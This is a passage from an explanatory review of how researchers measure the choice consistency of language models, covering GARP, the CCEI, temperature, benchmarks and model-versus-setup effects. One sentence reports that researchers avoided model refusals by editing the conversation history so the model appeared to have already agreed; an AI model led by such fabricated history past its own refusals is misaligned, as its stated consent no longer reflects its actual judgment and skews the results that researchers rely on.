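Chen and colleagues' null result is based only on valid answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to answer 4.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 per cent of the time at 1. If the model would have chosen badly in those cases, the published scores are too high.

A rough calculation gives the possible size of the problem. Suppose that the 9.8 per cent refers to whole runs, that the valid runs averaged 0.998, as in the risk baseline, and that the missing runs would have scored 0.72, like random allocations. The overall average would then be

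0.902 × 0.998 + 0.098 × 0.72 ≈ 0.971.

That is still high, but below the 0.980 that people averaged in the risk tasks. If the missing answers were instead single tasks within a run, leaving them out could only raise the CCEI or leave it unchanged, because fewer purchases would remain that could conflict.

The effect of dropping invalid answers depends on why they were invalid. A refusal such as "As an AI language model, I am not capable of making decisions on ..." has little to do with prices, so dropping it probably does little harm. An allocation that does not add up to 100 points is more worrying, because a model that gets the sum wrong may also get the prices wrong. Wang and colleagues replaced invalid answers until they had 25 valid ones, which keeps the number of choices constant but still filters out the failures.

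Goli and Singh instead avoided refusals by editing the conversation history so that the model appeared to have already agreed to take part in the survey. The choices they recorded may therefore differ from those the model would make without this edit.

Buchanan and Foster treat an answer outside the permitted options as a failure of rationality in itself. Their version of completeness requires the model to choose something from the menu, and they score it as the total probability that the model gives to the permitted answers. On this view, a model that refuses 10% of the time has a measurable defect, which is missing from a CCEI computed on the other 90%. Only four of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported the proportion of invalid answers.

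### Temperature as noise in a utility function

Buchanan and Foster give a mathematical account of what temperature does to a choice. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

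The paper shows that this is exactly equivalent to a random utility model, which economists have used since the 1970s to describe people whose choices vary. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes whichever total is highest:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

The disturbances εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long upper tail. The logit corresponds to the fixed utility, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. At τ = 0 there is no noise, so the model always picks the option with the highest logit.

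With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(d/τ) to 1, where d is the gap between their scores and τ is the temperature. The effect of temperature therefore depends heavily on the gap.

| Gap between the scores | Worse option chosen, τ = 0.5 | Worse option chosen, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 0.25% |

*Calculated from the softmax rule.*

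Noise often reverses close decisions but almost never clear ones, so, as Buchanan and Foster observe, changes in the strength of a model's preferences affect its choices only when it is nearly indifferent between the options. The formula also implies that halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap, so someone who sees only the choices cannot tell weak preferences at a low temperature from strong preferences at a high one.

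The equivalence holds for any set of scores, including absurd ones, so it does not prove that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster test separately whether the scores behave like a stable utility. The equivalence also applies to one token at a time. An allocation such as 80 and 20 takes several tokens, so in a budget task the noise enters at each token rather than once for the whole allocation.

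### Why small errors barely lower the CCEI

In a budget task, the close decisions are between neighbouring allocations. If a chooser's best allocation is 50 points on each good, then 45 and 55 is nearly as good, while 5 and 95 is far worse. If the scores a model gives to allocations roughly follow some utility function, noise will mostly move its choice to a neighbouring allocation that is only slightly worse.

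An example with two budgets shows what this does to the score. The chooser wants to split its points equally between two goods, and the prices are (1, 1.1) and then (1.1, 1). Without errors, it buys (50, 45.5) and then (45.5, 50). Each bundle would have cost about 100.5 points at the other prices, so the choices satisfy GARP. Now suppose it mistakenly shifts 5 points of spending to the more expensive good each time.

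| Prices | Points on each good | Bundle bought | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 45 and 55 | (45, 50) | 50 + 49.5 = 99.5 |
| (1.1, 1) | 55 and 45 | (50, 45) | 49.5 + 50 = 99.5 |

When the chooser bought either bundle, the other was now affordable with half a point to spare. The two choices violate GARP, but their CCEI is 0.995.

Adding more tasks cannot make this much worse. An equal splitter maximises √(x₁x₂). If it misses the equal split by k points, it gets a fraction

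√(1 − (k/50)²)

of the best utility it could have had, whatever the prices. It could have reached the same utility by spending that fraction of its budget perfectly. No bundle cheaper than that would have been better, so if every error in a run is at most k points, the same utility function fits the whole run at that level of efficiency and the CCEI can be no lower.

| Largest error in any task | Lowest possible CCEI |
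|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.995 |
| 10 points | 0.980 |
| 15 points | 0.954 |
| 20 points | 0.917 |

*Calculated for a chooser who aims to split its points equally.*

The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so small errors barely affect the score. The same reasoning applies to the proportional rule that GPT-3.5-Turbo's baseline choices fitted. With the exchange rates used in 2023, errors of up to 5 points could not have lowered its CCEI below about 0.99. Temperature could therefore have made the model's answers noticeably noisier, as the wider spread in ρ suggests, without visibly changing its average CCEI.

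Temperature might matter more for a model that aims for equal quantities of both goods, since small errors lower its CCEI much further.

Small errors should affect the GARP violation rate more than the CCEI, because the rate doesn't depend on the size of a violation. A run of 25 tasks contains 300 pairs of budgets, and many of these have similar enough relative prices for a 5-point error to produce a violation. Comparing violation rates across temperatures would therefore be a more sensitive test than comparing average CCEIs. Temperatures above 1 would also make the test more sensitive, and OpenAI's interface allows settings up to 2. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo already failed to answer nearly a tenth of the time at 1, and invalid answers might become the main result at higher settings.

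## Can the test itself create or hide sensitivity?

The test can both hide and create sensitivity. When a model already scores close to 1, a new setup can change many of its choices without visibly lowering the average score. A new setup can also change how hard the test is, for example by adding goods or replacing the budget line with a list, so scores may move even if the model's way of choosing stays the same.

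### Scores close to the ceiling

An average of 1.000, rounded to three decimals, allows a total shortfall of up to 0.05 across 100 runs. The average would round to 1.000 with one run at 0.96 or nine runs at 0.995, if all the others scored 1. GPT-4o averaged 1.000 in the risk tasks both in the baseline and with 21 options, so its violation rate could have risen from 1 to 9 per cent without changing the reported average.

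The same data could show a clear effect on one measure and a borderline one on another. GPT-3.5-Turbo's social choices had an average CCEI of 0.997, even though 19 of the 100 runs violated GARP. If a new setup doubled the number of failing runs to 38 and left the typical size of a violation unchanged, the average would fall only to 0.994. Comparing the two violation rates would give a p-value of about 0.003. A t-test on the average CCEIs would give about 0.05, assuming violation sizes follow an exponential distribution, with most small and a few large.

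If nearly every run already contains a violation, a worse setup can't raise the violation rate much, but it can still make the violations larger and lower the CCEI. The violation rate is therefore more useful for models with a CCEI near 1, and the CCEI is more useful for models that often commit violations.

### What a random chooser would score

A high score means little if random choices would also produce one. If one budget lies entirely inside another, for instance, no pair of choices from the two can violate GARP. In 1987, Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating choosers who pick a random point on every budget line and counting how many violate GARP. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, 99.9 per cent of the random choosers violated it.

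The appendix to that study also reports predictive success, which is the share of real choosers who pass minus the share of random choosers who pass. The subtraction hardly matters here because almost no random chooser passed, but it would matter a lot with budgets that are easier to pass.

This benchmark depends on the set of budgets used. Rewording the prices or multiplying every exchange rate by 1,000 doesn't change it, so a change in the test's difficulty can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's lower scores at high stakes. But giving the model a list of options does change the benchmark, as a calculation for two budgets with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) shows.

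| What the random chooser picks from | Pairs that violate GARP | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Any point on the line | 11.1% | 0.981 |
| 21 options, 5 points apart | 11.1% | 0.979 |
| 11 options, 10 points apart | 13.2% | 0.976 |
| The two ends only | 25.0% | 0.875 |

*Calculated for two budgets of 100 points.*

The differences between the first three rows are small, but they matter more in a full run because the worst of 300 pairs limits the CCEI. A random chooser with 11 options also picks one of the two ends in about 18 per cent of tasks, and the ends produce the largest violations. Random picks from a list would therefore probably average a CCEI below the 0.72 that random allocations score on full budget lines. GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst runs with a list averaged below 0.72, but they may have been no worse than random picks from the same lists.

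### More goods make violations rarer

For a fixed number of tasks, choosing among 20 goods is usually an easier test of consistency than choosing between two. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measure how demanding GARP is by the share of all possible choices spending the whole budget that satisfy it. This share equals the pass rate of random choosers. In their example with two budgets and two goods, it is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95.

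Their main theorem says that, with K goods and a fixed number of tasks, the share is at least

1 − C·e^(−cK).

The theorem assumes that the ratios between prices on different occasions stay within fixed limits, and that goods continue to differ in how much their prices change. If both hold, the share that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. C depends on the number of tasks, and c depends on how much prices vary.

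Every violation is a circle of purchases in which each bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the one before it. Crawford and Tian prove that at least one of these bundles must have been affordable at prices that were higher, on average across all the goods, than those the chooser paid for it. That bundle must therefore have consisted largely of the goods that were cheaper at those prices. A random chooser often buys such a bundle when there are two goods, but with 20, random spending spreads across cheap and expensive goods, so the bundle's cost roughly follows the average price and the bundle is unaffordable when that average is higher.

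With prices that varied as much as those in American supermarket data, more than 90 per cent of random choosers passed 10 tasks once there were nine goods. Even with 20 tasks, more than 90 per cent passed once there were 13 goods. Crawford and Tian also simulated 25 tasks with 20 goods, using the standard laboratory method of drawing prices, which Chen and colleagues followed. Sixty per cent of random choosers passed, compared with 0.1 per cent in the two-good tasks given to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

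Andrews notes that the 2023 tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that GARP may be harder to pass in richer settings, since a language model can answer far more questions than a person. More budgets make the test harder to pass, but more goods make it easier. Tailoring each question to the previous answer doesn't necessarily make it harder either. Crawford and Tian simulated a design that sets each new budget so that the last bundle is exactly affordable. With 10 goods and 20 tasks, 97 per cent of random choosers passed, compared with 77 per cent when the budgets were drawn independently.

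Stricter assumptions can restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and 10 tasks, almost every random chooser satisfies GARP. If the test also requires that preferences within each of six groups of four goods do not depend on the other groups, at most 7 per cent of them pass. But a perfectly consistent model could fail this stricter test if its tastes do not divide into such groups.

These figures describe random choosers, and a model's mistakes may follow a pattern. The Danish households studied by Crawford and Pless bought only about eight products per trip from tens of thousands, and their choices still appeared very inefficient. A model that put most of its points on a few goods could also violate GARP often. But a model might score higher with 20 foods than with two, or two wordings might give different scores with two foods and the same score with 20. In either case, the researcher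 would first have to check how random choosers scored.

### Ties that the CCEI misses

This invented example shows how an exact tie in cost can leave the CCEI at 1 when choices violate GARP.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other occasion's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion 1 | (2, 2) | (10, 40) | 100 | 100 |
| Occasion 2 | (3, 1) | (25, 25) | 100 | 70 |

On occasion 1, the chooser took (10, 40) when (25, 25) would have cost exactly its budget of 100 points, which reveals that (10, 40) is at least as good. On occasion 2, it took (25, 25) when (10, 40) would have cost 70 points, which reveals a strict preference for (25, 25). The two choices violate GARP. But shrinking the first budget by any amount puts (25, 25) out of reach and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

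Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability under four conditions:

- The researcher draws each task's prices independently from continuous distributions.
- Income is fixed or independent of the prices.
- Each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own task.
- The chooser spends the whole budget.

The main language-model studies do not fully meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues rounded their exchange rates to two decimals, so the distributions were not continuous. The third condition is a bigger problem, because in both studies the model's context included other tasks, which may have influenced its choices. The risk is probably small because a tie still requires an exact coincidence, and a researcher can rule it out by checking GARP directly.

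### What a score of 0.8 means

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, rejects the common reading of the CCEI as a measure of waste, in which a score of 0.8 means the chooser wasted 20 per cent of its budget. Saying that a chooser could have done equally well for less money requires a measure of how well it did. He argues that utility can't be that measure, because no utility function fits choices that violate GARP.

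He also tries the simplest alternative, which is to calculate the least the chooser could have spent on the same bundles. In his example, a chooser spends 1 on each of two occasions. The first bundle would have cost 0.8 at the second occasion's prices, and the second would have cost 0.5 at the first occasion's prices. The CCEI is 0.8, but buying each bundle on the other occasion would have cost 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent.

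Echenique prefers a more careful interpretation, taken from Polisson and Quah. If the CCEI is 0.8, some utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle more than 20 per cent cheaper. But under any utility function, the chooser could have reached the same utility for nearly 20 per cent less on at least one purchase. This describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, so it does not show what share of the whole budget a household or a model wastes.

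His second objection is that the CCEI can rank choosers wrongly. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Under the first set, they spend 10 per cent of the budget on the first good and 90 per cent on the second. Under the other, they do the reverse. Alice follows the first set in nine tasks out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8 because their worst conflict is the same. In another example, the chooser whose two sets of tastes differ more gets the higher score.

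The low scores in the language-model studies have the same problem. Qwen's average of 0.739 in the single-prompt risk tasks could come from erratic choices throughout or from matching just a few answers to the wrong prices.

### Other indices

Economists have proposed several alternatives that count or weigh violations differently. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes three that Chen and colleagues also computed:

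- **The Houtman-Maks index** is the largest number of choices that are consistent with each other. Dividing by the total number of choices turns it into a share.
- **The money pump index** measures how much a trader could earn by exploiting the contradiction. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) calls this trader an "arbitrageur". For one circle of purchases, the index adds up how much less each next bundle would have cost, and divides the sum by total spending on the circle.
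- **The minimum cost index** measures the cheapest way to remove every contradiction. Each revealed preference that the researcher ignores costs the difference in price between the two bundles, and the index divides the total by all spending.

The best score is 1 for the Houtman-Maks share, as it is for the CCEI, and 0 for the other two. These measures give the following results for Alice and Bob, who have a budget of 100 points per task.

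| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman-Maks, as a share | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Money pump, for each conflicting pair | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |

*Calculated from the prices and choices in Echenique's example.*

In each conflicting pair, one bundle would have cost 80 points and the other 60, so the trader gains 20 + 40 = 60 of the 200 points spent, or 0.30. The researcher must drop one task for Alice's Houtman-Maks share to reach 1, and five for Bob's. To remove Alice's contradictions, the researcher must ignore five comparisons at 20 points each, or 100 of the 1,000 points she spent. Bob has 25 conflicting pairs, so removing his contradictions means ignoring 25 comparisons, or 500 points.

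None of these indices is best for every purpose. The Houtman-Maks index treats a trivial contradiction like a serious one. The money pump index gives a separate figure for each contradiction, so the researcher has to choose how to combine them. Andrews adds that the money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, which avoids the problem with ties, but that it can jump when the chosen bundles change only slightly. Echenique says his argument about unstable tastes applies to this index too.

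In the 2023 baseline, the alternative indices agreed with the CCEI. On all of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo appeared highly consistent and did better than people in every domain, although Chen and colleagues report these differences only as significant at the 10 per cent level, compared with 1 per cent for the CCEI. The agreement is weak evidence, because between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP. A run that satisfies GARP gets a perfect score on every index, so the indices can disagree only about runs that fail. The alternative indices would be more informative for the reworded prices, the lists and the single prompts, where many runs failed badly, but both studies compare those setups mainly by the CCEI. Recomputing the Houtman-Maks share for Qwen's single-prompt runs would show whether a few tasks or most of them caused the low scores.

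### A hundred runs of one model

Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo at a temperature of 0 and treated its answers as deterministic. They drew the prices at random, so most of the variation between the 100 runs probably came from the budgets. If every run had used the same 25 budgets, the runs would have been nearly identical and provided little more evidence than a single run.

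A t-test on such runs can assess whether the same model, given the same prompts, would show the same difference on other budgets drawn in the same way. It can't show whether a different wording of the same condition would give the same result, because each condition used one main prompt, repeated 100 times. An experiment comparing two teaching methods would have the same weakness if each method had one teacher and one class of 100 pupils, since the teachers might explain the difference.

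A check in the study's appendix shows how alike the runs were. Chen and colleagues created 10,000 artificial choosers, each with 25 choices drawn at random from those of the real choosers. Mixing choices from different people produced a violation in 95.4 to 99.8 per cent of cases. Violations were much less common when the choices came from different runs of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Domain | Violations in the model's own runs | Violations after mixing its runs |
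|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% |

*GPT-3.5-Turbo's baseline, from Chen and colleagues.*

The model's choices were therefore largely consistent across runs. It couldn't copy answers from one run to another, so copying within a run can't be the main reason for the high baseline scores. This consistency also means that the 100 runs are repeated measurements of one rule, so a small p-value for the gap between the model and people doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is representative of language models.

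### Many tests and very small differences

Testing many conditions can also produce false alarms. Wang and colleagues compared personas with the baseline 112 times. At the usual threshold of 0.05, between five and six of these comparisons would look significant by chance if personas had no effect, so they controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The usual method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/112.

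The correction makes a rare effect harder to find. If only one persona changed one model's score, the p-value for that change would have to be below about 0.00045 to count as significant. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect without the correction would have about a 24 per cent chance with it.

The effect of the correction depends on how much scores vary between runs. The study's sample-size calculation for the risk tasks implies a standard deviation of about 0.012, assuming the conventional 80 per cent power. With 100 runs per condition, the smallest lone effect the study could reliably detect would be about 0.005 before correction and 0.008 after it. If a small model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, these figures would be 0.020 and 0.031. The correction therefore raises the smallest detectable effect only slightly for models with stable scores, but by more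 for models whose scores vary widely. Comparing the baseline with the average of all 14 personas would need only one test per model and domain, and would be more likely to detect a small effect that the personas share.

The opposite problem arises when scores hardly vary, because even a tiny difference can then be highly significant. GPT-4o's rise from 0.994 to 1.000 in the single-prompt social tasks was significant at the 1 per cent level, while Llama-3.1-8B's fall with a list was more than five times as large but significant only at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.033). A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which is very small if almost every run scores close to 1.

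GPT-4o's p-value of less than 0.01 implies that at least seven of its baseline runs scored below 1. Fewer bad runs could have lowered the average, but they would also have made the standard error too large for a t-test to give that p-value, with 100 runs per condition and the other condition scoring almost exactly 1. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek-V3, whose average social CCEI rose from 0.999 to 1.000, also with a p-value below 0.01. At least 7 per cent of its baseline runs must therefore have violated GARP.

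## Does the measured consistency belong to the model or to the setup?

Every CCEI comes from one model answering one version of the questions. To credit the score to the model, a researcher has to show that it would be similar in other reasonable setups. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score similarly across the question formats that Wang and colleagues tried. The two small models' scores vary with the format, and in the risk tasks the format determines which of them scores higher.

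### Model, setup and interaction

A researcher can split the average score of model m in setup s into four parts:

score(m, s) = μ + M(m) + S(s) + I(m, s).

Here μ is the average score over all the models and setups in the comparison. The model effect M is how far a model's own average lies above or below μ, and the setup effect S is how far a setup's average does. The interaction I is what remains of a score after subtracting μ, M and S. It is positive when a model scores higher in a setup than those three terms predict. If every interaction were zero, changing the setup would move all the models' scores by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

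| Risk tasks | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.860 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.897 |
| Average | 0.967 | 0.790 | 0.878 |

*Average CCEI from Wang and colleagues, with row and column averages added.*

Llama's average score is 0.019 above the overall average, and Qwen's is 0.019 below it. Scores in the multi-turn format average 0.088 above the overall average, and those in the single-turn format average 0.088 below it. If only these model and format effects mattered, Qwen's multi-turn score would be 0.948. It was 0.980, so the interaction between model and format is 0.032.

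The ranking reverses because the interaction between model and question format is larger than the model effect. Qwen leads Llama by 0.027 when the questions come one at a time (multi-turn) and trails by 0.102 when they come all at once (single-turn). Neither gap is likely to be noise. In the multi-turn format, Llama averaged significantly lower than the people in the 2023 experiment, whose average of 0.980 matched Qwen's. With 100 runs per model, the single-turn gap would be more than three standard errors even if each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2.

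In social choice, Qwen scores higher in both formats, by 0.133 in the single-turn format and 0.026 in the other. The interaction is nearly as large as in the risk tasks (0.027), but in the opposite direction. Llama lost 0.212 in the single-turn format and Qwen lost 0.105, whereas in the risk tasks Qwen lost 0.241 and Llama lost 0.112. Which model is more sensitive to format therefore depends on the domain.

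Averages across models can also mislead. The single-turn format lowered the risk score by an average of 0.089 across the four models, but two models' scores hardly moved and the other two fell by much more than that. Part of this difference between models could come from the scale, since a CCEI cannot exceed 1 and small errors lower it only slightly. The reversal between Qwen and Llama is more robust, because it would survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the four averages.

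Averaging over setups also does not settle which small model is more consistent. If the average includes the multi-turn, single-turn and listed-options formats, Llama leads in the risk tasks by 0.882 to 0.874. Without the single-turn format, Qwen leads by 0.941 to 0.903. The answer depends on which formats the model will be used with.

### Consistency within a fixed role

Andrews advises testing consistency within one fixed role because the axioms concern the choices of a single decision-maker, and he sees no clear reason why choices made in different roles should agree. A human adviser, for example, can invest cautiously for a retired client and boldly for a young one without contradicting herself. Andrews applies the same principle to contexts. A model should be consistent when it buys groceries and when it allocates a retirement fund, but researchers should test each separately.

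This position fits the common view that a language model has learned to imitate a vast number of possible characters and that a prompt selects one of them. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) contrasts this view with the claim that models have stable values of their own. If the common view is right, a CCEI would describe the character, and a low score in one role would be weak evidence of a low score in another.

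If every change of setup created a new role, a model's choices would only have to be consistent within one setup, and no experiment could show that its preferences depended on how the questions were asked. Andrews avoids this problem by treating wording differently from roles. He suggests writing several descriptions of the same formal problem and including the answers to all of them in the test, so that violations between paraphrases "count". His position therefore allows a model's preferences to differ between the roles of an elderly person and an economist, but not between two wordings of the same price.

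It also does not explain the low scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama and Qwen. In those experiments, each run used a single role and setup throughout, and the model's choices still conflicted with each other.

### Preferences that survive a change of presentation

Many users assign no role. Buchanan and Foster study how a model then handles an economic trade-off that the instruction leaves open, and ask whether the result is "stable enough to be treated as a preference at all". They vary the order of the options, their labels and the presence of an inferior alternative. The argument for this demanding standard is that a preference between two portfolios should depend on the portfolios, so if swapping the letters A and B changes the choice, the choice depends on something else.

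The 12 models Buchanan and Foster tested often failed the tests involving labels and added options, but their rankings were rarely circular. When the first two comparisons among three portfolios implied a ranking, the third agreed with it between 86 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. They still estimate each model's attitude to risk, so in practice they treat the failures as limiting the preference interpretation rather than ruling it out.

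Those high transitivity figures describe an average over two setups. Before checking the rankings, the researchers combined each menu with its mirror image to remove the effect of position. Suppose a model's score for portfolio X is 0.3 higher than for Y, and being listed first adds 0.5. X then leads by 0.8 when it is listed first, and Y leads by 0.2 when Y is first. Averaging X's lead over the two orders, (0.8 − 0.2)/2, recovers the underlying 0.3. That is the right way to estimate a preference, but a user who asks once, with Y first, will probably get Y.

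Training can change how much a model's preference depends on the way a choice is presented. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have specific attitudes to risk, using the utility function V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return and β is the penalty on risk.

| | Original | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
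| Same portfolio under both letters | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Inferior option added | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

*Llama 3.1 8B before and after training, from Buchanan and Foster. In the last two rows, 1 is the best score.*

Both copies learned the intended attitude and almost stopped favouring one letter. The paper presents this as evidence that the main failures are not fixed properties of the model. The evidence is convincing for label bias but mixed for added options, where one copy improved and the other got worse, although stronger preferences alone lower that score. The researchers trained and tested the copies on the same kind of portfolio question, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would carry over to budget tasks.

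### Do stronger models depend less on the setup?

A more optimistic explanation is that scores depend on the setup because weak models make mistakes that stronger ones don't, such as losing track of a long prompt or misjudging an option on a list. Wang and colleagues' results support this, because only the two small models scored much lower with lists and single prompts. If the pattern holds generally, the interaction between model and setup will disappear as models improve, and any sensible setup will give the same score.

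Four models are weak evidence of a trend, however. The two large ones also differ from the two small ones in developer and training, so their consistency may not be due to size. The budget tasks may also have become too easy, especially the risk tasks, where a strong model can apply one simple payoff-maximising rule in any format.

Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence on harder material. They took 100 statements about outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. To invent an example, a ladder might run from a town with undrinkable water to one with perfectly clean water. The researchers then asked each model to choose between every rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with half the trials in each order. A model should not become less likely to choose the town over an unrelated outcome as its water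 gets cleaner. A curve of seven win rates passes if it never falls from one rung to the next.

| Model | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

*From Ajayi and colleagues. Each figure covers up to 3,000 curves.*

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning improved all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger ones without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

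A curve fails the strict monotonicity test if it has a single small dip, but passes if it stays flat. A model that always answers "A" therefore passes, because it wins exactly ten of its 20 trials on every rung. So does a model that always picks the ladder statement, however weak the version. Some of the gain from reasoning could therefore come from more decisive answers rather than better ordering. The researchers also used other measures of trend because strict monotonicity alone cannot show what kind of failure occurred.

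Even with this caveat, the results count against the claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. They better fit the narrower claim that models make fewer errors when they can work through a question. Andrews regards the evidence that coherence grows with scale as contested.

### An audit across question types

In August 2026, a test of six newer models found a dependence on the setup that none of them had outgrown. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems in which a language model reads a person's description of what they want and then puts dollar values on the options. They asked for those values in two ways:

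- **Item query:** what is the most this person would pay for this item?
- **Offer-pair query:** given two items at listed prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent between them?

The answers to the two questions should fit together. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to 200 dollars for room X and 260 for room Y, and the listed prices are 150 and 180. Room X then leaves the traveller 50 dollars better off and room Y 80, so the price of Y could rise by 30 before the traveller became indifferent between the rooms. If the model answers 10 when asked directly how much the price of Y could rise, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

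Ford and colleagues assembled 300 queries about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a traveller's or tenant's wishes in each domain. Each model answered every query 15 times, each time in a new conversation. The researchers then searched for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the average answers. They let each item take any value, so a poor fit could not result from an oversimplified formula for how price, location and comfort combine.

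| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs where the two query types disagree | Pairs where they favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
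| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

*From Ford and colleagues. The error is what remains after fitting the best dollar values, as a share of the listed price. The last two columns cover 48 pairs and count only statistically clear cases.*

The researchers ran nine tests on each model, one for each description. Five of the models failed all nine after a correction for multiple testing, and Qwen failed four. Qwen probably failed fewer because its repeated answers varied more, which makes a discrepancy harder to detect. Its lower count is not a sign of greater consistency, since its error for hotels was the largest of all.

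The table partly supports the capability explanation. For hotels, the three leading commercial models had errors of about 19 to 20 per cent, compared with 23 to 45 per cent for the three models with public weights. But changing the type of question still reversed Claude Opus 4.8's preferred offer in six of 48 pairs, the most of any model.

Different roles cannot explain these results, because each test kept the description of the person the same and changed only the question. Answers were also inconsistent within the same type of question. Comparing two offers directly should give the same result as comparing the first with an intermediate offer, then the intermediate offer with the second, and adding the two results. The direct and indirect results differed significantly in 6 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

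Ford and colleagues' standard is stricter than GARP in one respect, because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever item they buy. Someone with a tight budget could break this rule and still maximise a stable utility function, so failing the audit does not imply a GARP violation. Budget effects might explain some of the small errors on flights and apartments, but they are less likely to explain average errors of 104 to 247 dollars on hotel rooms. The audit also used only one wording for each type of question, so a clearer offer-pair question might bring the answers closer together.

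### People change their choices too

Ford and colleagues point out that people also give inconsistent valuations, and that a designer needs to know whether a model departs from a single utility function more than the people it stands in for do. The same comparison with people applies to the CCEI. Economists attribute preferences to people whose choices shift with the wording of a question, so it would be odd to deny preferences to a model just because its choices shift too.

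Comparing models with people requires comparing how far their scores shift. When Chen and colleagues gave people and GPT-3.5-Turbo the same reworded prices, the model's CCEI fell nearly six times as far as people's. For a rougher comparison, Wang and colleagues report human averages from other experiments with comparable budget tasks, ranging from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choice. These experiments differed in their participants as well as their procedures, so the ranges probably overstate how much a change of setup alone shifts people's scores. Even so, Qwen's single-turn score of 0.739 for risk and Llama's 0.756 for social choice are far below the corresponding human ranges.

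A model can resemble people in one setup without responding to a new setup as they do. In the baseline condition, Wang and colleagues ran a version of the Turing test, repeatedly drawing one CCEI from a model and one from the human data and calculating which was more likely to have come from a person. All four models passed. But a perfect score of 1 is common among people, so a model that scores 1 every time will pass easily, even though no human group is so uniform.

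A closer comparison would put the same people and the same models through several setups. Chen and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition, so their results show how group averages change but not whether the same individuals remain the most consistent. There is also a practical reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a single person. When different people misread different questions, their mistakes partly cancel out in a market. But as Buchanan and Foster note, many people may delegate their choices to the same model, and its habits then affect how the market allocates resources.

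### When is it fair to pool choices across setups?

Combining a model's choices from all setups can produce a violation even when the choices within each setup are consistent. This happens, for example, if one persona buys only good A and another buys only good B, and each has 100 to spend, first at prices (1, 2) and then at (2, 1). Computing one CCEI from the combined choices seems natural if consistency belongs to the model, but the score would include this violation.

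| Choices | Bundle at (1, 2) | Bundle at (2, 1) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona who buys only A | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | 1 |
| Persona who buys only B | (0, 50) | (0, 100) | 1 |
| Both personas together | (100, 0) and (0, 50) | (50, 0) and (0, 100) | 0.5 |

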